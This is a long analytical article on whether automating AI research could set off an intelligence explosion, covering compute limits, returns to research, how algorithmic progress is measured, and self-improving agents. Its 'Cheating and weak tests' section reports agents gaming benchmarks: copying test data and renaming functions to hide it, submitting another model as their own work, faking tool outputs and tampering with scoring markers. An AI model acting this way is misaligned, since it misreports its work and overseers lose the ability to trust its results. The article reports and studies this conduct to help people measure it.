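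Theoretical work hasn't settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) examines when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but leaves shortages of training and experimental compute to future work.

### What the spending figures show

Epoch AI estimated that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. It started from the company's total spending on research and development compute, about $5 billion, which it derived from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. The documents, which include projections for the last quarter, list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research.

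Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. It put the cost of all the final runs at roughly $500 million. The other nine tenths of the spending covered experiments, but also synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used documents that both companies published before going public. Final training runs took 22.6 per cent of development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. These figures measure spending, and the experiments' share of the calculations performed is probably lower, because chips sit idle more often between trial runs and during debugging.

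Heavy spending on experiments shows that laboratories find them valuable at current prices, but it doesn't rule out replacing them with more research labour. A laboratory would spend this way if experiments were indispensable, but also if another chip were better value than another engineer. In the second case, very cheap AI labour would lead it to run fewer and better-planned experiments.

The figures suggest that a laboratory couldn't overcome a shortage of computing power by reassigning its existing chips. Cancelling every final training run in 2024 would have given OpenAI only about 11 per cent more to spend on the rest of its development compute. Diverting all the computing that served its customers, which cost $1.8 billion, would have added another 40 per cent.

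Whitfill and Wu may also have used the wrong ratio of research compute to final-run compute. If most "training" spending really went to experiments, the ratio was about nine to one, not one to three. An error of constant size wouldn't affect their estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade would.

### Progress that appears only at large scale

Training runs, as well as experiments, could leave an automated laboratory short of chips, because some better algorithms may bring gains only in very large runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. That estimate is a main source for the view that algorithms improve about threefold a year. The paper also noted that older designs can be more efficient than the transformer at small scales.

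Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions produced the gain in algorithmic efficiency. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all those tested cut it by less than a factor of ten together. The total at small scale was still below a factor of 100 after adding other studies' estimates for better data and other changes.

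Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes to see whether any gains grew with scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, did. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolation to about 10^22 operations, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gave a 352-fold gap. A better rule for dividing the training budget between model size and data improved efficiency by another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, the switch to transformers and the better rule made up 88 per cent of the gains the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

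So measured efficiency can rise without anyone discovering anything. A laboratory that trains a bigger transformer every year, without changing the design, will get further ahead of the LSTM because the transformer's advantage grows with size. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger models with one added feature that doubles efficiency at every size. The models' efficiency grows 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against a standard transformer.

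If training compute stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop too. Estimates of r would then be too high for a laboratory with fixed chips, because they credit researchers with efficiency that came partly from bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the laboratory lacks the compute to use the better algorithms.

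They also reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and so had little reason to look for methods that suited a fixed budget. If chips became scarce, or if someone told an AI system to improve itself on the chips it had, research could shift to getting more out of small runs, as some university laboratories already do.

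This is plausible, but there is little evidence that such a search would find enough. At a small scale of 10^16 operations, the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues examined gave perhaps a 20-fold gain over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain expected from better hardware. The field's leaders were aiming at larger models, so this figure probably understates what a determined search could achieve. Nobody knows by how much, because leading laboratories have never had to work for years with a fixed stock of chips.

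The evidence for scale-dependence has limits. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters (weights), so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. When they varied their main assumption by 25 per cent in either direction, two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gains they could account for. But they ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning and reasoning models became major sources of progress. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though those models also use much more compute for each answer.

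### Getting by with fewer chips

People who expect a software intelligence explosion say that AI researchers would find ways to learn more from the same chips. One way is to run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If a trial at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a laboratory can run a thousand trials with the compute needed for one full-size trial. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed reduction in the compute per experiment doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. The gain comes only once, so AI researchers would have to get steadily better at extrapolating to keep removing the bottleneck.

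Findings from small experiments have failed to hold for large models before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for how fast to increase model size and training data as computing power grows. Later work found the rule wrong for large models, partly because it was based on small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it brought a 3.7-fold gain.

Their own study is also some of the best evidence in favour of small experiments. They detected the transformer's growing advantage in models that needed almost no computing power by today's standards, because they compared trends across several sizes instead of results at one. But they knew in advance which designs to compare. An automated researcher would have to pick out the next transformer from thousands of candidates, many of which might look no better than the current design in a small test.

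A laboratory could also choose its experiments more carefully, but the direct evidence for this is weak so far. In Anthropic's test of research judgment, Claude often improved on a researcher's choice when it was a detour, but seldom when it was strong. Careful choice also has a limit. Because ideas interact, even a researcher who knew the exact value of each change would have to test them together. The separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured multiply to 21.7-fold, but the combined improvements gave only 7.9-fold.

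The evidence is best for more efficient code. AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1 per cent, and Claude has achieved far larger speed-ups on small test programs. The remaining room for improvement depends on how well laboratories already use their chips. For pretraining at MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu assume that chips do between 15 and 35 per cent of the calculations they could do in theory. Perfect use would therefore give an automated laboratory a large but one-time gain of about three to seven times as much computing from the same hardware.

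Better algorithms may not let a laboratory run more experiments at the frontier. They make experiments and final training runs more productive by the same factor, so if the laboratory uses the gain to train a more ambitious model, it can run no more frontier-size trials than before. It could keep its models small and run more trials, but then it would have to turn the results into a better system without a larger training run.

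### When the supply of chips can grow

In practice, better models help laboratories get more chips, so the stock is not fixed as the thought experiment assumes. This creates further feedback loops, including one through income. A more capable model attracts customers and investors, the company buys more computing power, and its researchers can run more experiments and train larger models. This loop could work even if labour and compute were strong complements, because both would be growing.

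Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. It also reported that the company committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds for 2026, roughly three times its total computing budget for 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. Investors might have supplied much of this money regardless of what the latest model could do, so the growth in spending doesn't measure the strength of the loop.

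When Cunningham and colleagues add income to their model, acceleration sustains itself only if the strengths of three feedback loops add up to more than 1. These are the core loop, a loop through training compute and data, and a loop through the compute that researchers use for experiments and AI labour. In the calibration that gave 9 per cent per point where 15 was needed, the core loop has a strength of a little under 0.6. The other two loops, which run through income, would have to supply a little over 0.4. Nobody has good estimates of their strength, and they are slower than the core loop because companies have to earn or raise the money, build data centres and wait for chips.

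Chip design creates another loop, in which better AI helps engineers design better chips, and better chips make AI research more productive. Davidson and colleagues give a general condition for networks in which research in one field raises the productivity of research in another. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

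Linked fields can therefore accelerate even if neither could do so alone. Suppose software research has a total elasticity of 0.8 and chip research one of 0.6, leaving them 0.2 and 0.4 short of 1. Suppose also that a 1 per cent gain in either field raises the yearly improvement in the other by 0.3 per cent. With two fields, acceleration requires the product of these cross-links to exceed the product of the shortfalls. Here it narrowly does, at 0.09 against 0.08. With cross-links of 0.25, the product would be about 0.06, and both fields would slow down.

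In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of the research in other fields. The model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. This result weakens the objection that a limited supply of chips must stop an intelligence explosion, because AI in the model can increase that supply. It doesn't support the forecast of years of progress within months on existing hardware, which depends on how well AI labour can replace experiments.

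The loops through money and hardware also depend on building things in the physical world. METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the next twelve months, but Anthropic's chip supply was still growing. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that speeding up the production of computing power from that level would require dramatic changes in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

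## Whether new ideas become too hard to find

Even with plenty of chips, a laboratory slows down if each improvement takes more work than the last and its research effort doesn't grow to match. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and the faster the remaining ones get harder, the lower the return to research, r. To keep efficiency doubling at a steady pace, a laboratory must multiply its research effort by 2^(1/r) with every doubling. If r is 2, it needs about 1.4 times the effort each time, and if r is 0.5, it needs four times. In the simplest case, a fully automated laboratory can sustain that pace on its own only if r is at least 1.

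### Estimates from the economy and from software

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues published *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They found that steady progress takes ever more researchers. In their data on the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014, research effort grew 5.15 per cent a year, to nearly 30 times its starting level. Productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew 1.41 per cent a year, to about 2.5 times its starting level. Dividing the growth rate of productivity by that of research effort gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom's own method gives 0.32.

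An automated laboratory with an r that low would slow down very quickly. But Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found the evidence weaker than it looks. They refitted the data with a model that allows for random fluctuations and got an r of about 0.25, but they couldn't rule out that research effort as Bloom measured it had no effect on productivity. Bloom's measure was spending on intellectual property divided by the earnings of male graduates, which is a crude way to count the research behind a whole economy's growth.

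Progress in software is easier to define. Erdil and colleagues tracked how much less computing the chess program Stockfish needed to play equally well between 2013 and 2024. They also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) and SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true). The ranges for these four fields are 90 per cent intervals.

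| Field | Estimated r | Effort needed for each further doubling, as a multiple of the last |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | 9 to 16 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.2 to 4.5 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.3 to 16 |
| SAT solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 | 1.1 to 1.7 |

Ideas seem to get harder to find much more slowly in software than in the economy as a whole. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes 1.25 as typical of the software fields. But only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and improving SAT solvers is not a proposed route to automating AI research. Eth and Davidson also based their range of 0.5 to 2 on past algorithmic progress, and its geometric midpoint is 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate a median r of 1.2 and a 60 per cent chance of acceleration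 after full automation.

The intervals are wide partly because the data are sparse and partly because it is unclear whose work to count. Suppose a program's efficiency grows 50 per cent a year. If the number of people working on that program grows 60 per cent a year, r is 0.83. If researchers in the wider field also contribute, and their number grows only 30 per cent a year, r is 1.67. Leaving out the growth in computing power for experiments also makes the estimate of r too high, because it credits researchers with gains that came from the extra computing power.

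*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that existing estimates for AI measure efficiency in training but not in inference, and that nobody knows whether research improves the two at similar rates. Counting gains in both could raise r, but removing the gains that appeared only because training runs kept growing would lower it.

### How fast algorithms have improved

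Much of the disagreement about r comes from its numerator, the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Researchers rarely observe this growth directly, so they usually estimate how much extra training compute alone should have improved a model's capability, then attribute the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. An error in the compute estimate therefore causes an error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, and compute estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain.

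The familiar estimate of threefold growth a year covers only pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues put pretraining progress lower, at 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole development process, which includes post-training. Sixfold growth is about midway between those two estimates in proportional terms.

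If research effort triples every year, r is the logarithm of the yearly gain divided by the logarithm of 3. The last column shows how r changes if effort grows fivefold instead.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | r if effort triples yearly | r if effort grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, frontier-sized models | 0.83 | 0.57 |
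| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 3.5-fold | Whole process, lower estimate | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| 6-fold | Whole process, midway value | 1.63 | 1.11 |
| 10-fold | Whole process, higher estimate | 2.10 | 1.43 |

If research effort triples, r is below 1 when algorithms improve 2.5-fold and above 1 when they improve 3.5-fold. Current methods can't measure algorithmic progress precisely enough to distinguish the two.

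The higher figures for the whole process should also be matched with all the effort that produced them. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, from better filtering of web text to expensive collections of post-training tasks. If part of a laboratory's tenfold gain comes from data it buys, that spending should count as research effort, and leaving it out makes r too high.

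### Low apples and high apples

All these estimates come from research that people did, and AI systems doing research might run out of ideas sooner. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest that today's agents do. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while agents quickly pick the low apples and can't reach the rest.

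If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share still on the tree is

h × e^(−(p + a)) + (1 − h) × e^(−p)

where p and a are the search efforts of people and agents, adjusted for how fast each one finds apples. Suppose an algorithm has 100 possible improvements, agents can reach 40 of them, and people search a tenth as fast for the same money. The table assumes that $1,000 lets agents find 90 per cent of what they can reach.

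| Budget | Improvements agents find alone | Improvements people find alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 36 | 21 |
| $2,000 | 39.6 | 37 |
| $3,000 | 40 | 50 |
| $4,000 | 40 | 60 |

Agents do better than people on a small budget but worse on a large one. Agents find fewer than four improvements with the second $1,000, so two agents are worth much less than twice as much as one. A laboratory gets the most for its money by using agents first and then switching to people. The agents' gains last, but people then progress no faster in percentage terms than before. Each new model therefore brings a one-time jump, although frequent releases could make the jumps look smooth.

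In early 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could advance a well-studied algorithm by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before they stalled. For example, the agent in Karpathy's autoresearch tried some 700 changes in about two days and kept about 20, which together made training roughly 11 per cent faster. Most of them adjusted settings. By contrast, people working on a small model invented Muon, a training method that cut the model's training time by 21 per cent in one step. Developers of much larger models later adopted it.

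The model doesn't rule out a runaway. If agents' discoveries make the next generation taller, the process can sustain itself as long as enough apples hang just above the present reach. A bare stretch of the tree would stall it, even with plenty of fruit higher up. A single value of r can't represent how the apples are spaced, because it treats all improvements as one stock. The model probably understates what agents and people can do together, because it leaves out the help that agents give to people and assumes that human discoveries don't create new low apples.

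### The price of one per cent

In July, METR (2026) compared how much people and agents can improve on the nanoGPT speedrun for a given budget. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR measured the *expenditure horizon* of agents, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, people achieve more for the same money.

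To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contestants, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that brought a combined 9.8 per cent speed-up. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record, then scaled up those estimates to match the contestants' recollections. It settled on about 16 hours for each 1 per cent speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

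Six models then worked alone, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each had 32 chips and could spend up to about $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived retesting, so their horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster, for a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent faster, for a horizon of $3,300. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes worth only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's.

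The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. At $1,000 for each 1 per cent, both horizons fall below $200, while at $10,000 Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400. The agents also wasted money on experiments, which made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR expects that better software would make the same gains cheaper but doubts it would make them much larger.

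Better models might find ideas that are too hard for earlier ones. The AI company Prime Intellect runs agents on a narrower version of the contest, in which they try to reduce the number of training steps by changing only the training method and its settings. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps in May, against 2,990 for the best human entry. In the company's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which compares 18 models, Opus 4.8's best result is 3,018 steps and the newer Claude Fable 5's is 2,726. Prime Intellect ran these tests itself, on a task that suits agents, but the results fit the idea that each generation of models can find harder improvements.

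The human results in METR's study are more relevant to r. While contestants cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half, each further 1 per cent improvement kept costing about the same. Taken literally, this means that ideas weren't getting harder to find (β was close to zero), and even a weak feedback loop would have been enough for acceleration. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and a single doubling of speed is a short test. At a β of 0.5, the cost would have risen by only about 41 per cent with the same number of contestants, and the estimates of human hours are rough enough to hide a rise of that size. The first 18 records had cost only about $200 for each 1 per cent, because contestants were mostly importing known techniques, and the cost rose more than tenfold once they had to invent their own.

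### Discoveries in the public record

If AI has made ideas much easier to find, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for a change of pace around January 2026 in public records from three fields. AI agents collected and analysed the data. METR checked their work but expects that some mistakes remain.

Disclosures of security flaws accelerated sharply. The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed nine in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, an encryption library, the count rose from six to 39 by early August. Many of the additional flaws were minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws linked to AI in the records, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21.

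Mathematics probably sped up too, but METR found this harder to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, though this may not reflect a similar rise in discoveries. AI also helped solve two problems and part of a third from well-known lists of open questions. METR considers this weak evidence of acceleration because such solutions have always been rare.

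METR examined seven data series on algorithmic progress and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The series included the nanoGPT contest, a similar contest for image recognition, text compression, commercial optimisation software and Stockfish, which kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. METR found this puzzling because AI companies had announced many algorithmic improvements made by their models.

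One possible reason is that people spent far more on finding security flaws. Another is that old software contained many flaws that were easy to find, whereas experts had already studied the algorithms in these contests closely. METR also considers it quite plausible that laboratories are making algorithmic discoveries they don't disclose. The public record isn't enough to calculate r in any case, because nobody knows how much effort went into each series.

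### How far software can go

Even a high r can't last if software gets close to a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If each round of research removes half the remaining waste, the first round makes the program 50 per cent faster, the second 17 per cent and the third 7 per cent. Agents have had some of their clearest successes on programs of this kind.

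People who expect a long acceleration reply that researchers can replace a process instead of refining it, for instance with a method that learns from as little data as a person needs. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve between a million-fold and 10^16-fold after full automation, or 20 to 53 doublings. The 700-fold gain in efficiency since GPT-2 also shows no sign of a nearby limit.

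A distant limit doesn't make progress towards it easy, though. The number of steps needed to multiply two large square tables of numbers grows as a power of their width. That power can't be lower than 2, because any method has to read every entry. The best proven value was 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.3713 in 2024, so 34 years of work closed about 1 per cent of the gap. The human brain is evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, but not that researchers can find it easily. Ceilings therefore help to determine how far an acceleration could go, but they are little help in judging whether r is above 1 today.

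### The values of r that remain possible

For AI research, the evidence is compatible with any r from about 0.5 to 2. A value much below 0.5 is hard to reconcile with the usual estimates. If efficiency has been tripling every year, an r of 0.4 would mean research effort had been growing about 16-fold a year. A value above 2 would require, for example, efficiency to grow about tenfold in a year while research effort only tripled.

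Within that range, the central estimates of r for software are mostly a little above 1, but they include gains that depended on growing computing power. For a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, r should be lower. It could be lower still if AI researchers ran out of reachable ideas sooner than people would have. However, if the true rate of progress were near tenfold, r would be above 1 even if effort had been growing fivefold. Laboratories could narrow the range considerably by publishing the training compute of their recent models and the growth of their research spending.

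## Whether improvements carry over to the next system

A laboratory with a high return to research can still slow down if its discoveries don't improve the next model. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or two good changes may cancel each other out. Sometimes a benchmark score rises only because an agent found the answer key. In each case, one generation of AI contributes less to the next than it seemed to.

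### A reproduction number for improvements

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev models this loss separately from the rest of the feedback loop. He measures AI's research capability on a logarithmic scale, by how cheaply it can do a fixed set of tasks. When capability rises a little, research productivity could rise too, and *a* is the size of that potential gain. Only a share of it, χ (chi), survives testing, integration, training and deployment. Meanwhile, the same rise in capability uses up some of the easier ideas, and σ (sigma) measures how much harder this makes further progress. The *reproduction number* is

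R = χ × a / σ

R works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which grows when each case causes more than one new case. If R is above 1, the effect of an extra improvement grows over successive generations of AI, and if R is below 1, it dies away. In the terms of the growth model, σ corresponds to β and χ × a to the core feedback loop, so R passes 1 when E does. χ is the useful addition because it separates what better models could contribute from what the laboratory manages to use.

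Burtsev calls χ "operational closure", but it can be high without a closed loop, for example in a laboratory where people quickly check the AI's work and adopt most of it. A fully autonomous laboratory has a low χ if its results often fail their tests. χ can also fall as agents produce more, if reviewers and experiments can't keep up.

Suppose a 1 per cent increase in capability would raise research productivity by 0.8 per cent if all the gain carried over to the next system, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by 0.5 per cent. If half the gain carries over, AI's help adds 0.4 per cent and productivity falls by 0.1 per cent overall, but if three quarters carries over, AI's help adds 0.6 per cent and productivity rises by 0.1 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing only χ for a laboratory whose first doubling of capability takes six months.

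| Share of the gain passed on (χ) | R | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 7% longer | 11.2 months |
| 62.5% | 1.0 | the same | 6 months |
| 75% | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.2 months |
| 100% | 1.6 | 19% shorter | 0.9 months |

These figures assume that each improvement helps with research at once. In practice there is a delay, which makes it harder to notice when R passes 1. Suppose capability triples every year, σ is still 0.5, and an improvement takes six months to make research more productive. The effect of an extra improvement would grow by about 2 per cent a year with R at 1.05 and shrink by about 2 per cent a year with R at 0.95, a difference too small to detect in benchmark scores.

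Fast progress isn't evidence that R is above 1, because in the simplest version of the model, more chips and staff speed up research without changing R. However fast the research is, each trip around the loop multiplies the effect of an extra improvement by at most R, so for a given R, amplification can speed up only if the trips take less time.

In one of Burtsev's simulations, R rises slightly above 1 and then falls below it again as ideas get harder to find, well before AI reaches the level he uses to represent artificial general intelligence. AI still reaches that level after about 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback. He chose the inputs for illustration because nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ directly, so these timelines aren't forecasts.

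Improvements can carry over to other laboratories. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.8 on their own, and each adds 0.3 to the other's, the pair has an R of 1.1. Progress across the industry could therefore sustain itself even if a study of either laboratory alone found its loop too weak to do so.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some small self-improvement loops have already run for many rounds. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that edits its own Python code, for example by adding a tool, and tests each new version on coding benchmarks. Its language model stays the same. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog essay, the agent raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20 to 50 per cent. The agent keeps earlier versions, so it can return to one that looked unpromising at first.

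The agent that solves the test problems also writes the next version of itself. Sakana AI makes the usual assumption that better coding brings better self-improvement. Comparison runs partly support this, since they suggest that self-editing contributed to the gains. Wang and colleagues instead designed their Huxley-Gödel Machine to choose versions by how well each version's descendants are likely to do. It outperformed earlier systems while using less processor time. One of its agents was developed with the small model GPT-5 mini. When that agent ran on GPT-5, it matched the best human-designed agents on a related benchmark, so at least some of the gains carried over to a different model.

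*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such gains transfer. The researchers work for Weco AI, which developed AIDE², the system they studied. In AIDE², one agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model, while a second agent rewrites the first agent's own code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new version does better on results hidden from the agent under test. Every version had the same budget and language model, so any gain had to come from better research methods, such as a better way of choosing which attempt to develop further.

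In eight days the second agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The best version's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by Weco's production agent, which people had spent two years developing. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The seven improvements came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they didn't arrive any faster as the run went on. This is unsurprising, because Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) doesn't count a system as self-improving if one agent improves another. Srikanth and colleagues also tried one of the discovered agents as the rewriter, and it too produced accepted improvements. But the results were too noisy to show whether it was a better rewriter than the human-built agent, and more runs would have cost too much.

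The gains transferred to new tasks. The final version matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. But on two of the four, the version from step 47 did better than the one from step 85, so some later gains on the selection tasks didn't carry over.

### Models that edit their own weights

Each of these systems changes only the software around a language model, but in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters changes its own weights without any training run. It studies its graded answers and looks for the cause of its mistakes before making the edit. The edit made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it hadn't seen, and its accuracy kept rising over eight consecutive sessions. Smaller models in one family either made no edit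 or damaged themselves.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a method in which a model compares one layer's activity on maths problems it solved with that layer's activity on problems it failed, then removes the difference from the layer's output. If the edited model solves more held-out problems, the change becomes permanent and the edited model writes the next edit. An earlier method, SEAL, discarded the new weights after each episode, so nothing carried over.

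The improver changes every round in these experiments, so they are closer to recursive self-improvement than AIDE²'s main run. But a model that solves more maths problems hasn't necessarily become better at finding edits. A direct test would give the original model and the edited one the same damaged model to repair, and compare how much of its lost performance each one restores.

### Training a useful model

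Rewriting an agent's code is much easier than building a good language model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a small version of the second task. Clark cites this test in his forecast, and Lambert thinks it deserves less weight. Each agent gets a raw model with up to about 4 billion parameters, a benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours on one chip. The agent must find its own data and write its own training code. The test covers all 28 combinations of four raw models and seven benchmarks.

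In March 2026 the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2 per cent. The raw models scored 7.5 per cent, and the official versions that professional teams had trained scored 51.1 per cent. Adding a few examples to the prompts raised the raw models' score to 18.1 per cent without any further training. Much of the agents' gain could therefore have come from teaching the models to follow instructions and use the right format, which Rank and colleagues consider relatively easy.

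AI agents sometimes beat professional developers at training a model for a single skill. One agent trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to make correct function calls (commands to other software) 89 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. But the agent trained the model only for this benchmark, while Google trained its version to do many things. A successor to a frontier model needs all its skills in one set of weights.

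Newer agents have come closer to the official versions. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5 per cent for one of the small models, against 44.8 per cent for the official version. It was ahead on function calling, with 93.5 per cent against 84, and slightly behind on science and health questions. The largest gap was in creative writing, where it scored 13.6 per cent against 49.2.

Some of the recent progress also comes from people. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that agents do consistently better on PostTrainBench when given tools and instructions based on human experience of planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. This automation is useful, but the agents didn't develop the methods behind the improvement.

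### Cheating and weak tests

Agents can also raise a score without making the model better. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for cheating, and in an extended round of testing it flagged 23 cases across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the best overall score, was flagged most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs. It copied test problems into its training data and in one case renamed functions, apparently to hide the copying. An agent using Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model as its own work after repeated failures.

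The judge may have flagged some runs wrongly and missed others it should have flagged. Still, some of the evidence is hard to explain innocently, such as a comment in one agent's code about repeating the test data to "overfit". The benchmark gave flagged runs the score of the raw model. Without such a check, a laboratory could mistake memorised answers for progress and build its next model from the wrong one.

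*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports similar problems with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which faked tool outputs and tampered with the markers used to score it. People kept the final verification outside the loop. The essay also notes that the large gains reported for two other systems were only on the tasks they had optimised for, so it is unclear whether they had learned anything more general.

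Cheating can become less common as a system improves itself. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often AIDE²'s agents exploited flaws in the scoring of a separate set of programming tasks. The rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent over the run, compared with 39 per cent for the human-built agent. The system never selected for honesty, but it graded agents on hidden results, so a trick that raised only the visible score would have gained them nothing. This may explain the fall, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

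Across the literature, Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement is strongest where the check on the model's work is strongest. They rank formal verifiers, which prove correctness mathematically, highest and a model's opinion of its own work lowest. Even an accurate check can stop being useful. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) notes that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish. The paper proposes a way past this limit, but a better test for frontier research would have to measure qualities that people find hard to score.

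### The cost of finding out what works

Checking revisions well takes a lot of computation. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) compared six kinds of agent on sequences of programming and computer tasks. One never changed, and five revised their notes, skills or control code along the way. The three most elaborate methods tested each revision by rerunning earlier tasks. They used more tokens on self-improvement than on the tasks, and checking accounted for 75 to 94 per cent of the self-improvement tokens.

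A much simpler agent kept one short page of notes on its failures and adopted each revision without testing it. It was at least as accurate as the three elaborate methods in every setting, and on average used 66 to 71 per cent fewer tokens in total. The elaborate methods also put between 24 and 53 per cent of their self-improvement resources into changes that no later task used.

A system can use far more tokens improving itself than the improvements save. On a sequence of 89 tasks, a method called Meta-Harness used 184 million tokens on the tasks, compared with 214 million for the agent with the notes, but it used another 578 million improving itself. If it stopped revising its code and kept saving tokens at the same rate, it would need roughly 1,600 more tasks to make up the difference.

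A frontier laboratory, by contrast, can use a good improvement in billions of answers, so an expensive check may be well worth the money. But its checks can also cost far more than rerunning a few programming tasks, since some changes to a model need a large training run to test. If agents propose more changes than the laboratory can afford to test, χ falls. Lowering the standard of proof would let more changes through, but some of them would be useless or harmful.

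### Faster algorithms without broader ability

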